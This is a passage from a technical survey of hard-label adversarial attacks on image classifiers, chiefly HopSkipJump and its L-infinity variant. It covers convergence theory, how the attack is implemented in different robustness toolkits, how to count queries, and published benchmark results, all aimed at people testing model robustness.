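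*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does bound the distance itself. Like the Opt Attack and Sign-OPT, its method searches over directions from $x^\star$ to minimise the distance $f$ to the boundary. It adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier movement into each new step. For an idealised version of the algorithm and a smooth, convex $f$, the expected gap between the current distance and the smallest one shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$ after $T$ iterations. The paper's corresponding rate for Sign-OPT is $\ln T/T$.

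The bound depends on the dimension through its constants. Let $m$ be the mean squared cosine of one estimate. If the attacker sets the theorem's free parameter equal to the smoothness constant, the bound for the version without substitute models shrinks by a factor of $(1+mT/2)^2$ after $T$ iterations. With 100 random directions, $m$ is about 0.021 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0004 for a 224×224 image. Reducing the bound to a quarter therefore takes about 96 iterations for CIFAR-10 and 4,700 for the larger image, which requires at least 470,000 queries.

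The convexity assumption is a more serious problem, because $f$ depends only on a vector's direction, not its length. Take a flat boundary at distance 1, perpendicular to the first axis. The distance to it is 1 in the direction (1, 0) and 1.41 in the direction (3, 3). If $f$ were convex, its value at the midpoint, (2, 1.5), would be at most the average of these, 1.21, but it is 1.25. In general, a smooth function that depends only on direction can be convex only if it is constant, and an attack would have nothing to minimise. The theorem may explain why momentum helps, but it cannot guarantee the rate for a real boundary.

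Xu and colleagues' experiments support momentum more than they support the theorem. They compared the method without substitute models against Sign-OPT on two ImageNet networks, with 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. Momentum gave a smaller mean L2 distance in three of the four comparisons, and the largest reduction was from 19.95 to 6.96. In the fourth, an untargeted attack on Inception-v4, its mean distance was slightly larger, at 9.30 against Sign-OPT's 8.79.

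Another group of attacks changes every pixel by the same amount and searches only for the best pattern of plus and minus signs. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) compares this pattern with the signs of the true gradient. With its constant set to 1, the paper's first theorem requires about 15 trillion random patterns for an even chance of finding one with a cosine of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image. (The paper prints this as $1.5^{13}$, but the formula gives $1.5\times10^{13}$.) The bound is very loose, but it shows why attacks need to combine labels instead of guessing whole directions. HopSkipJump's averaging reaches a cosine of 0.14 with 100 labels.

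A second theorem covers a search that flips the signs of large blocks of pixels first and then moves to smaller ones. It guarantees that the search matches more of the gradient's signs when the gradient is spread evenly over the pixels. If the average gradient value is a tenth of the largest and the search makes no selection errors, the theorem guarantees only that at least 55% of the signs are correct. Liu and colleagues also prove that, under assumptions about how the signs cluster, following the clusters in the starting pattern takes fewer queries than dividing the image into fixed blocks. None of these results shows that the search reaches the nearest adversarial example.

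*Contract And Conquer* guarantees an adversarial example for the target model within a chosen L-infinity distance after a limited number of rounds, which is closer to what a robustness tester wants. In each round, the attack finds an adversarial example for a substitute model and tries it on the target. If the example doesn't fool the target, the attack adds it to the substitute's training data with the label the target gave it.

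The guarantee assumes that the substitute learns each failed example with a safety margin and that its gradients stay below some limit. Together, these assumptions keep each new candidate from being too close to any earlier failure. Only finitely many candidates spaced this way fit within the allowed distance, so the process must end, but the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the dimension.

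The lemma also assumes that the white-box attack on the substitute succeeds in every round. If the target has no adversarial example within the chosen distance, this assumption must eventually fail, because every candidate would fail on the target until the available space ran out. A tester therefore cannot use the guarantee to determine in advance whether a model is robust at that distance.

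## Attacking under the L-infinity norm

Many robustness tests limit the L-infinity distance, the largest change to any single input value. HopSkipJump's version for this norm runs the same loop as the L2 version, but it returns to the boundary by clipping, steps using the sign of the estimated gradient, and uses a tighter search threshold. Theorem 1 covers only the L2 version.

### Returning to the boundary by clipping

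The L2 search blends the adversarial point $\tilde{x}$ with the original, which shrinks every change by the same factor. Under L-infinity this is wasteful, because only the largest change counts. The attack instead clips each value to a band of half-width $\alpha$ around the original value:

$$x(\alpha)_i=\max\{\min\{\tilde{x}_i,\;x^\star_i+\alpha\},\;x^\star_i-\alpha\}.$$

The binary search now runs over $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0$ the result is the original input $x^\star$. At $\alpha=D$, where $D$ is now the L-infinity distance between $\tilde{x}$ and $x^\star$, clipping leaves $\tilde{x}$ unchanged, so the result is adversarial.

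If the original image has three pixels, (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), and the adversarial point is (0.90, 0.25, 0.60), the largest change to any pixel is 0.40. The search therefore starts with $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.40.

| Half-width $\alpha$ | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

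Halving the distance to 0.20 alters only the first pixel. A blend with the same largest change would be (0.70, 0.225, 0.70), which also halves the other two changes without making the distance any smaller.

The formula in the paper by Chen and colleagues swaps the original and perturbed values in two places. With a half-width of 0.20, it would turn the example into (0.70, 0.20, 0.80), and it would undo every change that darkens a pixel. The code from MindSpore and Holistic AI clips correctly.

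Clipping shrinks the largest changes first as $\alpha$ decreases, so the search follows a bent path that can cross even a flat boundary more than once. The search still ends at an adversarial point, but not always at the nearest crossing on the path.

### Threshold, probe radius and search cost

In the L2 version, the search leaves a gap of at most $\theta D$ to the boundary. With clipping, every one of the $d$ values can be off by $\theta D$, which adds up to a Euclidean gap of at most $\sqrt{d}\,\theta D$. To keep the labels as balanced as before, the probes must be longer by the same factor of $\sqrt{d}$:

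$$\delta=d\,\theta D.$$

Chen and colleagues again want a radius of $D/d$, which gives

$$\theta=d^{-2},\qquad \delta=\frac{D}{d}.$$

Each search then takes $\lceil 2\log_2 d\rceil$ queries, which is 24 for a CIFAR-10 image and 35 for a 224×224 image, compared with 18 and 26 in the L2 version. Over 50 iterations on the larger image, this adds about 450 queries, less than 2% of a budget of 25,000.

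The shorter probes are a bigger concern. $D$ is an L-infinity distance here, but $\delta$ is still the Euclidean length of a probe, which is spread over all the image's values. At a distance of 0.05 from an ImageNet original, a probe typically changes each value by about $9\times10^{-10}$. The gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers from 0.5 to 1 is about 70 times larger, so rounding leaves most values unchanged. On CIFAR-10, at a distance of 0.031, the typical change is about three times that gap.

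Holistic AI's code avoids most of this problem by setting $\theta=0.01/d$, which makes the probe radius $0.01D$. Its searches also take only 19 queries on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet.

### Stepping by signs

The attack estimates the normal direction from probes as before, but keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the estimate $\hat{g}$:

$$\tilde{x}_t=x_t+\xi_t\,\operatorname{sign}(\hat{g}),\qquad \xi_t=\frac{\|x_t-x^\star\|_\infty}{\sqrt{t}}.$$

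Every value moves up or down by exactly $\xi_t$, with the same halving rule as in the L2 version.

A flat boundary with unit normal $v$ shows why signs help. Changing value $i$ by at most $\xi$ moves the point at most $\xi|v_i|$ deeper into the adversarial region, and a change of exactly $\xi$ in the direction of $v_i$'s sign moves it that far. The best step therefore changes every value by $\xi$, even where $v_i$ is tiny. Chen and colleagues give a practical reason for using signs, which is that they made the attack converge faster.

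### How reliable the signs are

Suppose the boundary is flat and all components of the normal have the same size, $1/\sqrt{d}$. The chance that one sign is right follows from the average of $B$ probes:

1. The expected value of one coordinate of the average is $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ times the normal's component, so its size is $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}\cdot 1/\sqrt{d}$.
2. A single probe's coordinate has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Averaging reduces this to $1/\sqrt{dB}$.
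3. The expected value is therefore $\sqrt{2B/(\pi d)}$ standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. The noise is nearly normal, which gives

$$P(\text{correct sign})\approx\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi d}}\right).$$

For 100 probes on CIFAR-10 this is $\Phi(0.144)$, or about 56%. A coin toss would get 50%.

| Image | 100 probes | 700 probes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56% | 65% |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | 50.8% | 52.2% |

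The components of real normals vary in size, which helps the attack. With 100 probes on CIFAR-10, the estimated sign of a component ten times $1/\sqrt{d}$ is right about 93% of the time. Errors are most common for small components, where a wrong sign does little harm.

### Why weakly correct signs still add up

With 56% accuracy, about 1,710 of the 3,072 signs on a CIFAR-10 image are right and 1,360 wrong. Each right sign moves the point deeper into the adversarial region by $\xi/\sqrt{d}$, and each wrong one moves it back by the same amount. The surplus of about 350 right signs takes the point roughly $6.4\xi$ past the boundary. Random guessing would typically give a surplus or deficit of only about 55, so the step almost certainly points the right way.

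For weak signs, the expected progress is $(2/\pi)\sqrt{B}\,\xi$, which does not depend on the dimension. With 100 probes, a step advances about $6.4\xi$ on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, because the smaller advantage per sign on ImageNet adds up over more values. With perfect signs, a step would advance $388\xi$ on ImageNet and $55\xi$ on CIFAR-10, so the expected progress is less than 2% of what is possible on ImageNet and 11% on CIFAR-10.

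Discarding the sizes of the coordinates loses little, since at this stage they are mostly noise. If the attack instead used the full estimate, scaled so that its largest coordinate was $\xi$, most values would move much less than $\xi$, and on CIFAR-10 the step would go only about a third as deep.

A perturbation also does not need every sign to be correct. Liu and colleagues cite results from SignHunter, a score-based attack, in which correct signs for the largest 20–30% of gradient components were enough to fool models on more than 70% of images.

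But clipping makes it harder to build on earlier progress. Suppose every value is already at the edge of the band and 60% have the right sign. The attack now takes a step as long as the current distance, using new signs that are 56% right. Clipping returns a value to the edge if its old and new signs agree, and the step cancels the old change if they disagree. This cancels a correct change in 26% of values and a wrong one in only 22%, so the search has to stop 25% farther from the original than before.

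Shorter steps reduce this damage because it then takes several wrong signs to completely undo the change to a value. Larger batches also help by making the new signs more accurate. The $1/\sqrt{t}$ step rule and the growing batches are therefore at least as important here as in the L2 version.

### Results against the earlier attacks

Chen and colleagues compared median L-infinity distances on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. The results below are for ResNet models, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

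| Dataset and goal | HopSkipJump, 1,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 20,000 | Boundary Attack, 1,000 | Boundary Attack, 20,000 | Opt Attack, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.127 | 0.019 | 0.073 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.134 | 0.010 | 0.379 | 0.038 | 0.339 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.057 | 0.007 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.248 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 0.329 | 0.091 | 0.615 | 0.326 | 0.486 |

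On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, the median perturbation for untargeted attacks on ImageNet fell from about 15 steps to 2. For targeted attacks, the median was still 23 steps after 20,000 queries, which is large enough to see.

The L-infinity comparison somewhat favors HopSkipJump, because Brendel and colleagues designed the Boundary Attack only for L2. On untargeted ImageNet attacks with 20,000 queries, the Boundary Attack's median perturbation was 3.2 times HopSkipJump's in L2 and 4.3 times in L-infinity. For the Opt Attack, also designed for L2, the ratio was 6 in L2 and 35 in L-infinity.

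BIM, a white-box attack that takes repeated steps along the signs of the true gradient, is a better comparison for this norm. Targeted BIM reached an average distance of 0.014 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet. Targeted HopSkipJump came close to that distance on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 to 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, only untargeted HopSkipJump, which has an easier goal, came close, after 10,000 to 15,000 queries.

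### Attacks designed for L-infinity

Later attacks search directly for a pattern of plus and minus signs. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) starts with a plus for every value and flips the signs in one block of the image at a time, using smaller blocks as it proceeds. It checks each flip with one query at the shortest distance found so far and runs a binary search only if that point is adversarial, as *CGBA* does with its starting images.

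*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) also avoids most of the binary search. It tests two flips at the same distance, and if only one fools the model, it keeps that one. Otherwise it adjusts the distance and tests both again. A version that chooses the distance based on the typical spread of boundary distances needs four queries on average to compare two flips.

Both methods assume that the best perturbation changes every value by the full amount. Wang and colleagues write that earlier work proved this, while Chen and Gu rely on a linear approximation and on experiments in which most solutions had this form. The assumption holds exactly for a flat boundary, but a curved boundary can have a closer point that no perturbation of this form reaches.

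Liu and colleagues' attack, DPAttack, also improves the starting pattern, building it from the frequencies in the original image without any queries. On a ResNet-50, the median distance to the boundary in the direction of this pattern was 0.069, compared with 0.318 for uniform noise.

They then ran untargeted attacks on 200 ImageNet images against the same kind of network. An attack succeeded if it fooled the model with no change larger than 0.05:

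| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues tuned HopSkipJump's batch size because its usual first batch of 100 probes would use up the smallest query budgets. Its success rate still barely changed after 500 queries. Against a CLIP image classifier, with the same limit of 0.05, it reached a 40% success rate after 40,000 queries, while the other three attacks exceeded 95%.

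Chen and Gu had found a similar gap on 1,000 ImageNet images with 10,000 queries, where HopSkipJump succeeded on 19.9% and RayS on 99.8%. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.031, the success rates were almost equal at 99.7% and 99.8%, though HopSkipJump's median query count was about twice that of RayS.

### Why HopSkipJump's success rates differ so much

The low ImageNet rates conflict with the original results. Chen and colleagues reported a median distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on a ResNet-50, so at least half of their attacks were within 0.05 by then. Different images and model weights are unlikely to explain a drop to about 20%.

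Rounding may be part of the reason. The MindSpore and Holistic AI versions use a probe radius of 0.1 in the first iteration, which is large enough to avoid rounding problems, and the formula after that. If the other researchers' code did the same but stored images as 32-bit numbers, the attack would work for one iteration on ImageNet and then stall. In Chen and Gu's ImageNet test, half of HopSkipJump's successes came within 183 queries, roughly the length of the first iteration.

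Rounding cannot fully explain the plateau, because on CIFAR-10, where it matters much less, Liu and colleagues report a success rate of only 53.5% after 4,000 queries, even with the looser limit of 0.05. A software fault is another possibility, since Foolbox has had a bug in its handling of the norm. A tester who sees a similar plateau should check the average label of each batch before concluding that the model is robust.

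Liu and colleagues blame gradient estimation itself, arguing that it needs too many queries to recover a direction in so many dimensions, particularly under L-infinity. A sign search has only two options per value, and it can test a whole block with one query because neighbouring pixels often need the same sign. HopSkipJump's independent probes don't use this similarity between neighbours.

The sign calculation above supports the argument for large images, where 100 probes do only slightly better than chance. But in the same ImageNet test, TtBA, which also estimates the normal direction, rose from 7.5% at 100 queries to 67.5% at 5,000. Estimating the normal slows an attack, but it does not explain why HopSkipJump stopped improving at about 20%. A tester evaluating an L-infinity robustness claim should also run RayS or ADBA, since a high HopSkipJump distance may reflect a stalled attack.

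## Running the attack from a toolkit and counting its queries

At least six toolkits include HopSkipJump, and differences between their versions change the result. On a 224×224 image, a default run takes about 6,700 queries in one toolkit and 36,000 in another. Some versions also skip the paper's final binary search. A result from "HopSkipJump with default settings" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which code produced it.

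### Which toolkits include the attack

IBM started the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library of attacks and defences, and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. An IBM team leads its development, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page. ART also works with models other than neural networks, including scikit-learn and XGBoost models, according to PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.18* page. The latest release listed on pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page is 1.20.1, from July 2025. As of June 2026, the repository had last changed in December 2025, according to OpenTrain AI.

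The HEART toolkit extends ART's attack class and adds a query counter. The Holistic AI toolkit's version of the attack has the same settings as ART's and almost the same main loop as HEART's, but it takes tabular data instead of images.

Foolbox comes from the research group of Matthias Bethge, one of the inventors of the Boundary Attack. It supports PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Foolbox Native* page. OpenTrain AI reports that the Foolbox repository was last changed in December 2025, and Foolbox's current documentation still lists HopSkipJump. The settings below are from Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks* page, which describes version 2.

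The version in CleverHans' attacks module needs a TensorFlow session, an interface from TensorFlow 1, so it is mainly useful for repeating older experiments. MindArmour is the security toolkit for Huawei's MindSpore framework. Chen and colleagues also published their own code, with an example attack on a CIFAR-10 network.

### Settings and defaults

Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* documentation gives the defaults in the first column, which HEART and Holistic AI share.

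| What it sets | ART, HEART, Holistic AI | Foolbox 2 | CleverHans | MindArmour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | `max_iter` = 50 | `iterations` = 64 | `num_iterations` = 64 | `num_iterations` = 20 |
| Probes in the first batch | `init_eval` = 100 | `initial_num_evals` = 100 | `initial_num_evals` = 100 | `init_num_evals` = 100 |
| Most probes in any batch | `max_eval` = 10,000 | `max_num_evals` = 10,000 | `max_num_evals` = 10,000 | `max_num_evals` = 1,000 |
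| Inputs per call to the model | `batch_size` = 64 | `batch_size` = 256 | `batch_size` = 128 | `batch_size` = 32 |
| Search threshold | fixed in the code | `gamma` = 1 | `gamma` = 1 | `gamma` = 1 |
| Distance | `norm` = 2 | `distance` = mean squared | `constraint` = L2 | `constraint` = L2 |

MindArmour's documentation gives its default as 64 iterations, but the code runs 20.

The `batch_size` setting controls how many inputs the software sends through the model at once, which affects speed and memory but not the number of queries. Despite its name, it does not set the batch size $B$. Holistic AI's code accepts this setting but never uses it.

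The size of the first batch scales the sizes of all later batches. According to Foolbox's documentation, a larger first batch is more time-efficient but may be less query-efficient.

`gamma` multiplies the search threshold, which is $\gamma/d^{3/2}$ for L2 and $\gamma/d^2$ for L-infinity. In MindArmour's code, `gamma` also multiplies the probe radius after the first iteration, so changing it doesn't affect the ratio between the radius and the threshold.

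In Foolbox 2, CleverHans and MindArmour, `stepsize_search` sets the step-size method to either repeated halving (the default) or a grid search. MindArmour's grid search tries 20 step lengths and can take 540 queries per iteration on a 224×224 image, compared with about 27 for halving and a single search. Over the default 20 iterations, the grid search could use more queries than all the probes combined.

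A targeted run needs a starting image, which is supplied through `x_adv_init` in ART, `starting_point` in Foolbox 2, `image_target` in CleverHans and `set_target_images` in MindArmour. For runs that start from noise, ART's `init_size` limits the number of noise images (100 by default). ART's `mask` restricts the attack to chosen input values, and its `resume` option continues an earlier run. Without `resume`, a second call restarts at iteration 1, with a small batch and a step as long as the whole distance.

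The attack must also know the range of allowed input values. CleverHans and MindArmour assume 0 to 1. MindArmour rejects a negative minimum, so if a network expects normalised inputs that include negative values, the tester should put the normalisation inside the model. HEART uses the classifier's stated range if there is one. Holistic AI's code always uses the smallest and largest values in the data it receives. In a table with ages up to 90 and incomes up to 100,000, the attack would try ages up to 100,000 unless the tester rescales the columns first.

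### How many queries a run takes

With a first batch of 100, the batch in iteration $t$ has $100\sqrt{t}$ probes, rounded down. Over $T$ iterations the total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}100\sqrt{t}\;\approx\;67\,T^{3/2}.$$

Doubling the number of iterations therefore takes about 2.8 times as many probes. Each iteration also needs one binary search and at least one query to test the step. The totals below are for an L2 attack on a 224×224 image when the first step tried in each iteration succeeds. They exclude the queries used to find a starting point.

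| Iterations | Default in | Probes | Total with the paper's threshold | Total with Holistic AI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | 840 | 970 | 920 |
| 20 | MindArmour | 6,200 | 6,700 | 6,500 |
| 50 | ART, HEART, Holistic AI | 23,900 | 25,200 | 24,700 |
| 64 | Foolbox 2, CleverHans | 34,500 | 36,200 | 35,600 |

A budget of 1,000 queries allows only five iterations, and 10,000 allows about 26. If a tester compares two models by attacking one with Foolbox 2's defaults and the other with MindArmour's, the first receives more than five times as many queries and may look less robust for that reason alone.

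The settings `max_eval` and `max_num_evals` limit the number of probes in one batch, not the total. Chen and colleagues warn about this in their code's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. They advise users to count model evaluations themselves and to raise the number of iterations if they want a longer run.

A tester who sets `max_eval` to 1,000 in ART, intending to allow 1,000 queries per image, would still use nearly 25,000 over the default 50 iterations. The setting caps each batch, and a cap of 1,000 would not limit batches until after iteration 100. The default cap of 10,000 has no effect for the first 10,000 iterations, by which point the run has used about 67 million probes.

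A cap that is too low does more harm, because it stops the batches from growing. The example in HEART's documentation sets both the first batch and the cap to 10, so all 50 iterations use 10 probes each. On a flat boundary in CIFAR-10, that gives a cosine of about 0.05 between the estimated and true normals in every iteration. With the default settings, the cosine rises from 0.14 to 0.36. The example's settings are suitable for quickly checking that the software runs, but not for testing robustness.

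### Keeping count

MindArmour returns a query count for each image. The count includes every query except the one that finds the original label in an untargeted run. HEART stores its count in `total_queries`, along with the query number of each adversarial input it finds.

With other toolkits, a tester can wrap the model's prediction function in a counter. The counter must add the number of inputs in each call, since a single call may contain 64 or more. It should also be running before the attack searches for a starting point.

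The wrapper can also enforce a query budget. The toolkits stop after a set number of iterations, and the 50th iteration alone uses over 700 queries, so a run rarely uses exactly the budgeted number. If the wrapper saves the closest adversarial input so far and stops the run when the budget runs out, the tester can compare attacks at the same number of queries.

A hard limit also prevents a run from hanging. The code in HEART, Holistic AI and MindArmour halves the step until the new point is adversarial, with no limit on the number of attempts. If someone gives MindArmour a starting image that the model does not assign to the target class, the halving may never end.

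Running time does not closely follow the query count. HEART sends probes to the model 64 at a time, so the probes of a 50-iteration run take about 400 calls. A binary search needs each answer before it can choose the next input, so the searches and step tests take another 850 calls on a 224×224 image, assuming Holistic AI's threshold. The searches and tests make up only about 3% of the queries but two-thirds of the calls. On a graphics processor, where one input can take nearly as long as 64, they could account for most of the running time.

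### Which threshold and radius the code uses

MindArmour's code sets the search threshold to the paper's $d^{-3/2}$, and Foolbox 2 and CleverHans document the same formula. Holistic AI's code uses $0.01/\sqrt{d}$, as the earlier Boundary Attack++ did. ART and HEART probably do too, given how similar their code is to Holistic AI's. A tester can check the source of the installed version.

The looser threshold gives the longer probes of Boundary Attack++, which are probably safer for large images because of 32-bit rounding. Foolbox 2 calculates in 64-bit precision by default, but this doesn't help if the model converts its inputs to 32 bits.

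In MindArmour, a user can get the longer probes by setting `gamma` to $0.01d$, which is about 31 for CIFAR-10 and 1,505 for a 224×224 image. The same value works for both norms.

Holistic AI and MindArmour both use a fixed probe radius in the first iteration, which a comment in Holistic AI's code attributes to the original source code by Chen and colleagues. If an ImageNet run starts 11 units from the original image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the first radius is 0.1, whereas the paper's formula gives 0.00007. From the second iteration onward, Holistic AI's radius stays at 1% of the distance, while MindArmour's drops by a factor of more than a thousand. A successful first iteration in MindArmour is therefore no evidence that later ones are working.

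For L-infinity attacks, both toolkits draw each value of a probe uniformly between −1 and 1 and then rescale the probe to the required length, whereas the paper draws probes uniformly from a sphere. In thousands of dimensions the choice makes little difference unless the normal depends on only a few input values, and even then the signal changes by less than 10%.

### What the missing final search does to the distance

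Like Holistic AI, HEART omits the final binary search and returns the point where the last outward step ended. After $T$ iterations, that step can be as long as $1/\sqrt{T}$ times the distance to the original.

The L2 distance usually grows by much less than this, because most of the step runs sideways. With $\eta$ for the relative step length and $\rho$ for the cosine between the step and the line from the original, the reported distance is too large by a factor of

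$$\sqrt{1+\eta^2+2\eta\rho}.$$

If that line meets a flat boundary at a right angle, $\rho$ is the accuracy of the direction estimate. After 50 iterations, that accuracy is about 0.36 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet, so the reported distance is about 6% too large on CIFAR-10 and 2% too large on ImageNet. After five iterations, the errors are about 18% and 11%, respectively.

Under L-infinity, the error is usually the full length of the step, because the last search leaves many values at the edge of the allowed band and the sign step pushes some of them farther out. If the step needs no halving, the reported distance is 14% too large after 50 iterations and 45% too large after five.

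This can change the result of a test with a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, and the attack finds a boundary point at a distance of 0.028, but the distance after the last step is 0.032. The tester would count the image as robust even though the attack had already found an adversarial example within the limit.

One more binary search from the returned input fixes this, and takes 13 to 24 queries at Holistic AI's threshold, depending on the norm and image size. HEART also records the distance of every adversarial input it queries, so taking the smallest also recovers the L2 result. Its separate list of per-iteration distances has the same problem as the output, because the code measures them after the outward step. Both lists contain L2 distances even in an L-infinity run.

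### Which label the attack tries to change

In an untargeted run, HEART, Holistic AI and MindArmour try to change the label that the model gives the original image, whether or not that label is correct. If the model already misclassifies an image, the attack may use thousands of queries to find a change that corrects the label, which gives a positive distance for an image that needed no attack. The tester should classify every original first, and either exclude the misclassified images or count their distance as zero.

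MindArmour also treats any labels passed to `generate` as targets, so a tester running an untargeted attack must pass `None`. If the tester passes the correct labels and no starting images, the attack searches for noise that the model assigns to the correct class. It either finds none and marks the run as a failure, or returns an input that the model classifies correctly and marks it as a success.

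### The Foolbox bug that ran the wrong norm

A Foolbox user reported in GitHub issue 494 that HopSkipJump always ran its L2 version, even when the user asked for L-infinity. A maintainer traced the fault to one line in version 2 of Foolbox, which read the attack's default distance instead of the one the user chose. The maintainer's suggested correction raised an error, and the user proposed a slightly different correction. The issue has no linked fix, so it is worth checking that line in any copy of version 2 still in use.

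If the decision boundary is flat and the components of its normal vector follow a Gaussian distribution, the nearest point in L2 is about three times as far away in L-infinity as the nearest point in L-infinity. A model tested with the faulty code could therefore look about three times as robust as it is, even if the attack worked perfectly.

A tester can detect the problem in the output. After an L-infinity search, many input values have changed by exactly the same amount, which is the largest change in the image. After an L2 search, usually only one value has changed by the largest amount.

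Foolbox 2 also measures L2 attacks by mean squared distance by default. For inputs between 0 and 1, multiplying it by $d$ and taking the square root gives the L2 distance. For example, a mean squared distance of 0.00001 on a 224×224 image is an L2 distance of 1.2.

### An example run on ImageNet

A demonstration of ART's version attacks a photograph of a koala on a ResNet-50. Its first batch has 10 probes instead of 100, and it records the L2 distance every ten iterations, up to 190. In the targeted version, the attack starts from a photograph of a tractor and keeps the label "tractor". The distances below are on a scale of 0 to 1. The query counts are estimates from the batch schedule, assuming Holistic AI's threshold and no halving.

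| Iterations | Queries, estimated | Untargeted distance | Targeted distance | Time, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 59.4 | 174.1 | 1 second |
| 10 | 390 | 32.4 | 60.9 | 31 seconds |
| 50 | 3,200 | 11.9 | 34.3 | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 8,400 | 5.5 | 16.8 | 13 minutes |
| 190 | 20,700 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 32 minutes |

Neither attack had converged. The untargeted distance still fell by about 6% over the last ten iterations. Its final value is about three times the median of 0.84 that Chen and colleagues reported for ImageNet after 20,000 queries, though one image is weak evidence of the typical result.

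The later iterations take longer because their batches are larger. The first ten took 31 seconds and the last ten took 152, while the speed stayed at roughly 10 to 13 queries a second. At about 11 queries a second, ART's default 50 iterations would take 38 minutes per image, or 26 days for a thousand images. A modern graphics processor would be much faster, but timing a few images before starting a large test is still worthwhile.

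The demonstration also repeats the untargeted attack with a mask that lets only a random tenth of the input values change. The final distance was 2.6, almost the same as without the mask. This fits the earlier calculation that searching a random subset of dimensions neither helps nor hurts the direction estimate. With enough queries, the masked attack should do worse than the unmasked one, because its smallest possible distance on a flat boundary is about three times as large.

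Anyone repeating the run may need to adapt the code. It relies on TensorFlow 1 behaviour, and ART dropped support for TensorFlow 1 in version 1.20.0, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* page.

### What to report

A report of a HopSkipJump run should state:

- the toolkit and its version, with any changes to the code
- the norm, the image size and the scale of the input values
- whether the attack was targeted, and how it chose its starting points
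- the number of iterations, the size of the first batch and the cap on later batches
- the search threshold and the probe radius, including any special rule for the first iteration
- the number of queries per image, counted at the model and including the search for a starting point
- whether the distances come from the last point, the closest point or a final binary search
- how many images the model misclassified before the attack, how many runs failed to start, and how the results count both groups

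## How well the attack performs, and against what

In its original L2 tests, HopSkipJump needed fewer queries than the other hard-label attacks, and it broke two defences that gave attackers no useful gradient. Newer attacks beat it on large images, by a factor of nearly four in one comparison. On small images, the best of them are only a few percent ahead once every attack has enough queries.

### The original L2 results

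Chen and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with at most 25,000 queries per image. They used 100 correctly classified test images from ten classes for ImageNet and 1,000 for each of the other datasets. In targeted runs, every attack had the same target class and the same starting image.

The table gives median L2 distances for pixel values between 0 and 1. The target is a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet for the other datasets.

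| Dataset and goal | HopSkipJump, 1,000 queries | Boundary Attack, 1,000 | Opt Attack, 1,000 | HopSkipJump, 20,000 | Boundary Attack, 20,000 | Opt Attack, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 2.46 | 6.14 | 6.79 | 1.48 | 1.50 | 2.07 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.56 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2.53 | 7.83 | 8.21 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 1.06 |
| CIFAR-100, untargeted | 0.20 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
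| CIFAR-100, targeted | 6.12 | 9.30 | 12.43 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 4.06 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 9.75 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 0.84 | 2.71 | 5.26 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 71.99 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 10.95 | 40.92 | 53.78 |

On every dataset except MNIST, HopSkipJump's median perturbation was smaller after 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack's was after 20,000, so it needed about three-quarters fewer queries. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the medians were 2.30 for HopSkipJump and 2.71 for the Boundary Attack.

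HopSkipJump's advantage over the Boundary Attack is mainly speed. On MNIST, where an image has only 784 values, HopSkipJump had nearly converged by 5,000 queries, with a median of 1.67, and the Boundary Attack had almost caught up by 20,000. On ImageNet, neither attack had converged when the queries ran out, so the gap was still wide.

An L2 distance of 0.84 on an ImageNet image is equivalent to changing every value by about half a step on the 0–255 scale, which nobody would see. The targeted median of 10.95 is equivalent to about seven steps.

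After 1,000 queries, the untargeted median was smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but the targeted median was more than twice as large. With 100 classes, some wrong class is likely to be close to the original image, while any one chosen class is likely to be farther away. The choice of network mattered much less than the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, a 121-layer DenseNet gave an untargeted median of 0.12 after 20,000 queries, compared with 0.13 for the 20-layer ResNet.

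### Compared with white-box attacks

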